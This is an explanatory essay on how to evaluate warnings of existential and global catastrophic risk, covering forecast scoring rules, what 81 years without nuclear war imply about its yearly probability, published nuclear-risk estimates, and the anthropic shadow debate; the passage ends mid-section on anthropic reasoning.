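# How to score a research field whose warnings concern catastrophes that have not happened

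## What it means to grade a field that warns of catastrophes

Research on existential and global catastrophic risk concerns events that could kill a large share of humanity, cause its extinction, or permanently ruin its prospects. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. People who make forecasts normally build up a track record. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and has a few hundred such results after a year. But a forecast of a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 can be checked at most once, decades later, and only if humanity survives.

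Governments and philanthropists act on such claims anyway. A 2022 law, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress a report every ten years with expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years. So how far to trust those experts is a practical question.

### The two kinds of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify, even if it killed nobody. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a 2008 book he edited with the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković brought "global catastrophic risk" into wide use, according to *The state of global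 catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025).

Definitions of existential risk and global catastrophe vary. The U.S. Code limits existential risk to extinction, which excludes the endless dictatorship. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that a definition confined to life on Earth would give the wrong result if our descendants had left an uninhabitable Earth and were thriving on other planets. Definitions of global catastrophe differ on size. Baum (2009), in a review of the 2008 book, gives its threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. By that threshold, any pandemic that kills more than ten million people qualifies. Jehn and colleagues describe COVID-19 as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, which puts it just short of their threshold. Two forecasters who expect the same events can therefore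 give different probabilities for "a global catastrophe" if they define it differently.

### Who the warners are

A warner is anyone who publicly says that a catastrophe is likely enough to act on. Some warners are individual researchers who write about "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk." Jehn and colleagues searched a bibliographic database for documents that use either term and found about 10 a year around 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. Roughly three in five of the publications come from authors based in the United States or Britain. Many of the most prolific authors work at a handful of institutes, such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. That concentration matters for grading because warnings from colleagues who read the same work are not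 independent, and ten of them may carry little more information than one. The search also misses many of the people who have warned about nuclear war the longest, because they use neither term. Nuclear war did not form its own research cluster in the results, although scholars have studied it for about as long as they have studied man-made climate change.

Funders also warn of catastrophes, mostly through the work they pay for. The largest sums come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation until recently called Open Philanthropy. The *ai safety funder bulletin* puts its grants for AI safety alone at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. A separate Coefficient Giving fund, for catastrophic-risk work outside its AI and biosecurity programmes, has given more than $400 million in over 250 grants.

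### A probability, a warning and a priority

Warners make three different kinds of claim, and they need different kinds of grading.

The most explicit kind of warning is a probability. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning a generalist with a proven record on short-run questions, gave 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that cites these figures, opposes using them in government. The essay is more favorable to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The statement gives no probability, so nobody can score it until somebody decides what probability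 it implied.

A priority is a choice about where effort should go, and it depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, what prevention costs and what else the money could buy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, imagine a government that already spends $10 billion a year watching for asteroids. Its advisers could have the asteroid risk exactly right and still be wrong to keep the programme, if the same money would save more lives by guarding against engineered pandemics. A priority can also be sound even if the disaster never comes. *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*, from Open Philanthropy, acknowledges how little feedback such choices get. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk staff judged a grant by how much it reduced the chance of an event endangering billions of people, while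 their colleagues in global health put more weight on evidence, precedent and track record.

Arguments about the field's record often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another. But a funder can choose a good cause and avoid wasting money even if its probabilities were inaccurate.

### How forecasters keep score

Probabilities are the easiest of the three to grade, because forecasting researchers have settled methods for them. These start from resolution, the settling of a question by a stated rule once the facts are known. "Will a pandemic that begins after today kill more than 10 million people before 2040?" resolves yes if a named agency's count passes 10 million in time, and no otherwise. After that there are three common measures, which Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, set out side by side:

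- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should occur.
- The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% earns 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.
- The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and higher is better. The same 70% forecast earns −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

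(Some authors, Karger and colleagues among them, double the Brier score so that it runs from 0 to 2, which is worth checking before comparing figures from two papers.)

The Brier and log scores are both "proper" scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Measuring calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who is more likely to be chosen. Another forecaster, who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else, is worse calibrated but far more useful.

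A forecaster can earn a good average Brier score without any special knowledge of rare events, which matter most in grading warnings of catastrophe. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no skill on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who knows nothing special about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses scores better, averaging about 0.1 (lower is better).

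### Why one non-event settles so little

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe over a decade at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. This tenfold disagreement could change a government's budget.

| Estimate | Brier score, no catastrophe | Brier score, catastrophe | Log score, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

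If the decade passes without the catastrophe, both researchers have almost perfect Brier scores, about 0.0001 apart. An onlooker who began with even odds on which researcher was right should then favour the lower estimate by only 50.2% to 49.8%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, and should move the same onlooker to 91% in favour of the higher estimate.

Asking many more questions helps less than one might expect. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they consider. One always reports that probability, and the other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever it is lower. For the first to have a 95% chance of ending up with the better record, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score. Most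 of the noise in this comparison comes from the two forecasters answering different sets of questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation brings the requirement down to around a hundred thousand forecasts under either score, which is still out of reach for anyone who forecasts catastrophes.

Underestimates show up as soon as the event happens. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then occurs gets a log score of minus infinity and can never recover, whereas the Brier penalty is only 1, which later forecasts can offset. Karger and colleagues prefer the log score for existential risks partly for this reason. Some scholars would go further and penalize underestimates more than overestimates, because they consider missing a real catastrophe the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues object, rightly it seems, that if forecasters have a reason to inflate their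 probabilities, nobody can tell whether those probabilities are what they believe. Policy-makers can add caution when they decide what to do.

### Warned or not, happened or not

For warnings without numbers, the natural approach is to sort cases into four boxes.

| | The catastrophe happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | A correct warning | A false alarm, an averted disaster, luck, or an event still to come |
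| **Nobody warned** | A miss | Usually justified silence, which nobody records |

People get angriest when experts fail to warn of a disaster. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter; the country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Research on existential risk, though, can have no record of correct warnings or missed ones, because a full extinction would leave no one to record them. Nearly everything the field has said is a warning about a catastrophe that has not happened.

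Warnings of catastrophes that have not happened may have nothing in common except that outcome. Suppose someone warned in 1985 of a war that has never come. The danger may have been imaginary. It may have been real until people removed it, whether because of the warning or for some other reason. Or it may have been real and never removed, and the world was lucky. If the warning gave no date, the war may still come. More than one of these explanations can be true, as when a treaty removes half of a danger and luck prevents the other half from causing a war. And if the warner put the chance of war at 10%, then even the warner thought war was unlikely.

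In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated against a health or environmental danger that did not exist. In about a third of the cases, including acid rain, the danger was real. In another third, the science was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner excluded most of the rest for other reasons and counted only four as false positives: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight.

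However, four false alarms is too low a count for grading the people who issue warnings. Hansen and Tickner were grading regulators, so they excluded alarms on which no government acted. These included the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, a false alarm by any ordinary standard. They also required high scientific confidence that the danger was absent, and hardly any warning about nuclear war or AI could be confirmed or refuted with that much confidence. Their finding that a third of cases were unsettled applies best to such warnings. Even when scientists can study a hazard in laboratories and patient records, it often remains unclear long after the warning whether the warning was right.

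### Other obstacles

Such a field is hard to grade, first because the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence about whether a warning was right. If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, they also remove the evidence that the warning was right, which is often called the prevention paradox. The public tends to remember the warnings that came before disasters and forget the rest. A claim with no date or threshold can be reconciled with almost any outcome. And indicators that resolve quickly may have little to do with the catastrophe, a problem that Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their plan for early-warning questions.

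People who examine forecasts only after a disaster tend to favor the forecaster who always predicts disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 observations and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all the cases, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against the good forecaster's 2.12. Forecasters can work this out for themselves, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting temptation to exaggerate, which carries no penalty while the world stays calm because nobody is checking. Specialists still evaluate forecasts this way. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts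 for Extremes?* (2026) cites recent comparisons of weather models that looked only at forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred.

The remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For catastrophic risk, that means collecting every warning a person or institute has issued, including the embarrassing ones, before checking how any of them turned out.

Such a record can draw on several kinds of evidence. One is the years without a catastrophe, though survivors may see a biased sample of history. Others are near misses, precursor events, and disasters that people averted after a warning. Some expert forecasts have passed their dates, and the XPT's short-run questions have begun to resolve. Researchers have also devised substitute scores that can be calculated before the outcome is known. Historical records show what earlier warners got right and wrong,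 and which warnings changed what people did. Graders can also judge decisions by what people knew when they made them, and dated forecasts and bets can give later graders a better record than today's.

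## What the years without nuclear war show about its yearly probability

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, a span of 81 years as of August 2026. Some people see this as evidence that nuclear deterrence works, meaning that the threat of retaliation discourages nuclear powers from striking first, while others think we have been lucky. Fairly simple statistics can show how strongly the record supports either view.

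The simplest calculation assumes that the probability of nuclear war has been the same every year since 1945, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. Neither assumption is true, but it is easier to see how much error they cause after doing the basic sums.

### The arithmetic of zero events

If the yearly probability of nuclear war is p, the chance of getting through one year without one is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through 81 years is (1 − p)^81.

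| Yearly probability | Chance of 81 years without an event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

If the probability of nuclear war were 10% every year, the chance of going 81 years without one would be about 1 in 5,000, compared with about 44% if the yearly probability were 1%.

Statisticians often set an upper bound on the yearly probability, p, by finding the value at which 81 years without nuclear war would have had only a 5% chance. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6% a year. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. If p was higher than 3.6% throughout, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period was less than one in twenty. The bound is not a best guess, and the record gives no lower bound above zero, because zero events are always compatible with zero risk.

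A best guess requires a prior, which states how plausible each value of p seemed before the first year of data. Laplace's rule treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. It adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 1/83, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, puts more weight near 0 and near 100%. It adds a half to the events and one to the years, which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

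Few people would say that either prior describes what they believed about nuclear war, since both give it a 50% chance in the first year. Suppose someone in 1945 had no idea whether the yearly risk was nearer one in ten or one in a million, and treated each tenfold range between one in a million and certainty as equally plausible. After the same 81 years, that person's best estimate would be about 0.14% a year, almost nine times lower than Laplace's.

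The start date matters too, though not in the way one might expect.

| Method | From August 1945 (81 years, no event) | From August 1949 (77 years, no event) | Counting the 1945 bombings (82 years, one event) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 3.6% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Equal weight per factor of ten | 0.14% | 0.14% | 1.2% |

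Starting the count in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, instead of just after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki changes the estimates very little. Including the bombings at least doubles every best guess. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, from 2019, begins by counting one nuclear war in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year, and then explains that this is a poor guide because the United States was the only nuclear power in 1945 and had no retaliation to fear. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, add that Japan did not know the weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have coerced it into surrender. These are good reasons for leaving the bombings out, but an analyst who starts counting just after the only event on record has chosen the start date by looking at the data. Starting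 in 1949 avoids this problem because the Soviet test is an independent reason to choose that date.

### How well the record separates rival estimates

The quiet years are powerful evidence against very high estimates. They favour 1% a year over 10% by more than 2,000 to one.

The years without nuclear war are much weaker evidence for distinguishing between lower yearly probabilities. The chance of a record this long is 92% if the yearly probability is 0.1% and 44% if it is 1%, a ratio of about two to one. Someone who began with even odds between those two figures should now favour the lower one by 68% to 32%. If we require odds of 20 to one to call the matter settled, the period without nuclear war would have to last about 330 years in total, until roughly 2276. The record is nearly useless for distinguishing 0.01% from 0.1%, where the ratio is 1.08.

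Unfortunately, most of the serious disagreement is in this lower range, where the stakes are large. Over an 80-year life, a risk of 1% a year means a 55% chance of nuclear war, and 0.1% a year means an 8% chance.

### Published estimates beside the record

Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public key cryptography who turned to nuclear risk in the 1980s, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), a published debate with Vinton Cerf, explains the figure. Hellman bases his ceiling of 10% on the absence of such a war so far, and his floor of 0.1% on a judgment about how many dangerous crises a thousand years would bring. His estimate of 1% is the midpoint between them on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. It depends heavily on the floor, since lowering the floor to 0.01% would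 give a central estimate of about 0.3% by the same method.

Rethink Priorities combined several kinds of evidence to estimate a yearly probability of 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for an exchange between the United States and Russia, though it calls its figures "deceptively precise." The first estimate appears to include the 1.4% historical frequency, so it is not an independent check on the record. The second matches the plain average of three numbers: 0.9% from a model of war by false alarm, 0.24% from a survey of security experts, and 0.01% from superforecasters. Their geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates vary this widely, is about 0.13%.

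*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent survey, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year over 21 years. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or from about 0.05% to nearly 1% a year.

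Other people have given higher figures. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20% for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No such attack occurred in those ten years. The highest individual estimate listed in Scouras's *Framing the Questions* is from the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 10–20% a year. In April 2026 the Nobel laureate David Gross told an interviewer that the yearly chance of nuclear war had risen from about 1% after the Cold War to about 2% (Ghose, *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, 2026). Gross said this was "not a rigorous estimate."

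| Estimate | Event | Yearly probability | Chance of 81 quiet years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin, in Scouras | Terrorist nuclear explosion in a US or European city | 10–20% | 0.02% or less |
| Lugar survey, in Williams and colleagues | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% | 16% |
| Gross, in Ghose | Nuclear war | 2% | 19% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 41% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% (0.3–3%) | 44% (78–8%) |
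| Rethink Priorities | US–Russia exchange | 0.38% | 73% |
| Experts, in Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 82% |
| Superforecasters, in Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |

The rows cover different events, so they do not all contradict one another. A single bomb used on a battlefield would count under the Lugar survey's question but not under a question about 10 million deaths. Still, none of these events has happened since August 1945, so the same test applies to each row.

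The years without nuclear war are strong evidence against only Garwin's estimate, and the last column overstates that evidence. He was describing the threat in 2007, so his estimate should be tested against the 19 years since then. The chance of getting through them without nuclear war was about 13% at 10% a year and about 1% at 20%. His upper figure therefore looks wrong, but the record doesn't rule out his lower one. The Lugar median and the top of Hellman's range are somewhat hard to reconcile with the record, though neither puts the chance of no war below the usual one-in-twenty threshold. Estimates of about 1% a year or less fit the record easily.

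The 81 years without nuclear war barely test Gross's 2% estimate, because he applies it to the present and not to the whole period. If the risk had doubled from 1% to 2% five years ago, the chance of getting through all 81 years without a nuclear war would have fallen only from 44% to 42%. The conclusions he draws from it need more care. At 2% a year the chance of nuclear war reaches 50% after about 35 years, as he says, but there is still a 36% chance of going 50 years without one, which is hard to call "very small." According to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, he has also called 35 years the "half-life of humanity," which treats every nuclear war as an extinction. In a 2008 survey of risk researchers that Rethink Priorities cites, the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people was about 35 times the chance of one that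 ends the species.

The record doesn't help settle the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. It would take around 1,500 years without nuclear war to favor the superforecasters' 0.05% a year over the experts' 0.24% by 20 to one. Some disagreements are far wider. Kwong and colleagues report that in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the following month. Their estimates ranged from 5 in 100 billion to 2 in 10,000. Even the highest, repeated every month, would come to only 0.24% a year.

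### Calm years and crisis years

The risk of nuclear war varies from year to year. Bunn's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), a set of lecture slides, treats any armed crisis between nuclear powers as dangerous, and lists Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, Ukraine in 2022, and India and Pakistan in 2025. President Kennedy later said that during the Cuban missile crisis he had put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even." Twenty-six years after the crisis, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of nuclear war at no more than one in 100. If war would have meant nuclear war, Kennedy's estimate implies that the couple of weeks of the crisis carried as much risk as 40 to 70 years at 1% a year, while Bundy's implies no more than one such year.

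Uneven risk affects the arithmetic less than it might seem. The chance of a period without nuclear war is the product of each year's chance of avoiding one, so the record limits the total risk over the period, however unevenly that risk is spread. If every year carries a 1% risk, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 44%. If 1962 carries a one-in-three risk and the other 80 years carry 0.5% each, the chance is 45%. Nobody could tell these two histories apart by counting years, but they imply different forecasts for a calm 2027 and very different advice, since the second would justify putting most of the effort into avoiding another crisis like the one over Cuba.

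A past average is therefore a weak guide to any particular year. In 2022 a forecasting report, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, about the same as its forecasters thought typical of the Cold War. American intelligence reportedly saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. Both estimates can be reasonable, because the second depends on an encirclement that never happened and concerns a much smaller use of nuclear weapons.

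The assumption that years are independent is a bigger problem. The same leaders, weapons and doctrines carry over from one year to the next, so 81 years are not 81 separate experiments. To take an extreme case, an analyst in 1945 might see an even chance of deterrence working perfectly or working badly and leaving a 10% risk of nuclear war each year. The analyst would then put the risk for the coming year at 5%. A grader who treated the years as independent, each with a 5% risk, would calculate a 1.6% chance of 81 quiet years and judge the estimate to be poor. But the analyst's actual view implied a 50% chance of that record. The 5% fairly reflected the analyst's uncertainty in 1945. Repeating it in 2026 would be a mistake, because the quiet years should by then have all but ruled out the bad case.

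So the years without nuclear war count most heavily against people who kept a high estimate of its yearly probability throughout, and much less against people who gave a high estimate early and then lowered it.

### How long a peace must last before it means something

There is no earlier record of nuclear war to compare with the decades since the Second World War, but there is one of large wars. Historians call these decades the "long peace," and some credit nuclear weapons for it. If the number of large wars had clearly fallen, that would at least suggest that something about the world had changed.

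Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and reviewed the methods in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. He called a war "large" if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, meaning at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

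Clauset tested whether chance could produce this apparent improvement by simulating histories in which the odds of a war being large never change. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real list of sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the long peace. Long lulls between the worst wars are normal because war sizes vary so enormously. A stretch as violent as 1914–1939, which had ten large wars, appeared in about 11% of the simulations.

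Clauset then estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance at the usual 5% level. Even if no large wars had occurred after 2003, the required time would have been only a few decades shorter.

The 62% slightly overstates how easily chance explains the quiet stretch, because it lets the stretch fall anywhere in 181 years. People who believe in the long peace have reasons, including the bomb, for expecting a change in 1945. A better test of their view is how often chance alone would leave the particular stretch after 1945 so quiet, and a rough calculation from Clauset's counts gives about 15%. A 15% chance is more suggestive of a real change than 62%, but it is still far from proof.

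Another objection is that the world's population has grown, so the same number of deaths is now a smaller share of humanity. On that measure, war has nearly always declined. Clauset replies that dividing by population assumes a war grows in proportion to the number of people alive, including people nowhere near it, and that there is little evidence for this. He also accepts that his model leaves things out, and said in the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

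Clauset claims that any change in 1945 was not dramatic enough to show up yet in the number and size of wars, so a moderate change remains possible. Neither the long peace, which optimists sometimes cite, nor the simulations, which warners sometimes cite, can therefore prove whether deterrence works.

### Whether to use numbers at all

The record permits such a wide range of estimates that one could give up on them, which is roughly what Cerf, who co-invented the internet's core protocols, argues for in his exchange with Hellman. He agrees that the risk is unacceptable, but he thinks that mathematical arguments confuse many people, that others will twist the numbers to suit themselves, and that even a frightening estimate would only start a dispute about the estimate. He prefers an image that Hellman invented. A man in a vest of explosives sits down beside you and explains that he isn't a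 suicide bomber, because the two buttons that set off the vest are in Washington and Moscow. You would still get away from him as fast as you could. Cerf thinks a few cases in which luck prevented disaster are enough to make the argument, and that any positive risk of a global nuclear war is too much.

Hellman argues that without numbers nobody can be shown to be wrong. He quotes two former US defense secretaries. James Schlesinger said the country would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity," while Robert McNamara said that human fallibility and nuclear weapons, combined indefinitely, "will destroy nations." If each man had to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war and name the highest risk he would accept, other people could see where they differed and check the estimates against history.

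Describing a probability in words can mislead people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance," which he reportedly took as encouragement. Williams and colleagues, who tell that story, also cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. But numbers have also been misused at least once, as Cerf feared. The Lugar report highlighted an average answer of 29% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and policy advocates repeated the report's results, though Scouras points out that individual answers ranged from 0 to 100%.

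Hellman's case for estimating the risk is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to grade warnings. The explosive vest analogy is persuasive because listeners assume the risk is high, and a listener who assumed it was one in a million would feel free to stay seated. The claim that "any positive risk is too much" also can't help a government choose between two policies that both leave some risk. Estimates should be given with their range, which would address much of Cerf's concern about misuse.

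The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the Doomsday Clock since 1947 to express how near the world is to catastrophe. Between 1947 and 2004, its settings ranged from two minutes to midnight (1953) to seventeen (1991). But the *Bulletin* has never defined the scale, and Scouras asks whether ten minutes means half the probability of five. Since nobody can answer, 81 years without a nuclear war can't be evidence for or against any setting of the clock.

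## Does our own survival distort the record?

A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so the 81 years without nuclear war may not be a fair sample of what could have happened. Some researchers conclude that survivors' records make the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are, and that analysts should raise their estimates to compensate. If they are right, simply counting the years without a catastrophe overstates the evidence against people who warned of one.

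### The argument for a correction

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the idea and gave it a formula in *Anthropic Shadow*. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that nobody could find in their own past, because nobody would have survived to look. For example, geologists have found no crater from a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth in the last million years. *Anthropic Shadow* argues that geologists could never have found one, so the missing crater does not show that such impacts are rare.

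Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in a given stretch of the past. They have in mind an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have cut humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. P is the chance that the event happens, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it if it does. Either there is no eruption (probability 1 − P), or there is one and humanity survives (PQ), or there is one and humanity dies out (P(1 − Q)). Nobody looks back on the last of these, so the chance that a survivor finds an eruption in the past is

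PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the chance of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and the chance that humanity survives one, Q, is 0.1. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, 5% have one that humanity survives, and 45% end in extinction. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors contains an eruption. Survivors would therefore put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, when the true chance is 50%, or 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, which is why Ćirković and colleagues put no trust in estimates drawn from the historical record for events that are certain to kill everyone.

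They apply the correction only to hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, that are still poorly understood, and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes qualify, though astronomers can reduce the distortion for asteroids by counting those still in space.

### Why long survival cancels it

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that no correction is needed. Its main example, Supervolcano, has one person in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack, who lives after many generations, knows Q and wants to estimate P. The geological record shows him how often eruptions have happened, and none of them ended life.

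Thomas thinks Jack should take the observed frequency as his estimate of P, as he would with a coin he had tossed many times. The 5.5 is calculated correctly, but it is a prediction of what survivors will find when P is already known, and Jack is trying to estimate P from what he has found.

To infer P from the record, Jack has to use everything he knows, including that life has lasted this long. Suppose Q is again 0.1 and he finds one eruption in the past eleven periods. He is deciding between a P of 1/11, which matches the record, and the "corrected" figure of 1/2.

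| What Jack learns | Chance if P is 1/11 | Chance if P is 1/2 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by about 280 to one |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 10% | 39% | 1/2, by about 4 to one |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 1/11, by about 72 to one |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is evidence for a higher P. But the first row is much stronger evidence for a lower P, because a world with frequent deadly eruptions would probably have ended long ago. Thomas objects that believers in the shadow use the second row and forget the first. When Jack uses both rows, he gets exactly the same 72 to one that he would get if eruptions were never fatal.

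The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* supports this. If there are N occasions for a disaster, each with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β, the chance of seeing k disasters and surviving them all is proportional to α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k. Lethality appears only in the last factor, which doesn't contain α. So once Jack knows how many disasters there were, knowing how deadly they are doesn't help him estimate how often they happen.

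Jack's record can still seem misleading, since every Jack who survives to ask the question has a reassuring one. Will Howard raised this objection in the discussion under Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper. He imagined a player who must keep drawing balls from a jar and dies if one is red. After many rounds, a surviving player may choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Howard thought the player should ignore the streak of safe draws, but he withdrew the objection after writing a simulation in which learning from the streak gave the best results.

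Suppose, for example, that half the jars have 1% red balls and half have 20%. After 30 rounds, about 74% of the players with the safer jars are alive, compared with roughly 0.1% of the others. More than 99% of the survivors therefore have a safer jar, and they are right to draw again.

### Fishing nets and centenarians

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from comparisons with ordinary sampling errors. In one, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns nothing about smaller fish, because she could not have caught any. In another, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He can't draw any conclusion about the diet from this, because he chose only people who were still alive.

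Thomas accepts both verdicts but thinks they depend on how the sample came about. If Sarah's net had been designed to catch every fish in the pond, its big holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. If David had picked his ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either case, but she learns something about small fish only if the net was made to suit the pond. So the fact that we could not have seen a fatal eruption doesn't settle what our survival shows.

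Statisticians correct for survival when someone has selected only the survivors. *Likelihood-based inference for birth-death processes with composite birth mechanisms* (2026) tried to recover the infection rates behind 200 simulated epidemics, all chosen because the infection was still circulating at the end. Estimates that ignored this selection were visibly inaccurate. The central question in the dispute is whether Earth resembles one of those epidemics or one of David's randomly chosen young people.

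To argue that nobody picked Earth out in this way, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. She studies Earth's history and learns everything Jack knows. Jill would have been around to see a fatal eruption on Earth, so her own survival doesn't distort the record she sees, and she can treat Earth's long survival as evidence in the usual way. The only relevant fact Jack knows and Jill doesn't is "I am Jack," and it is hard to see how that could bear on the frequency of eruptions.

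### Reasoning from one's own existence

Thomas admits that his argument depends on a disputed assumption. He thinks that if Jill knew the chance of an eruption, she should expect one with exactly that probability, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live. Philosophers who study what we can infer from our own existence do not all agree. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe the two main rules:

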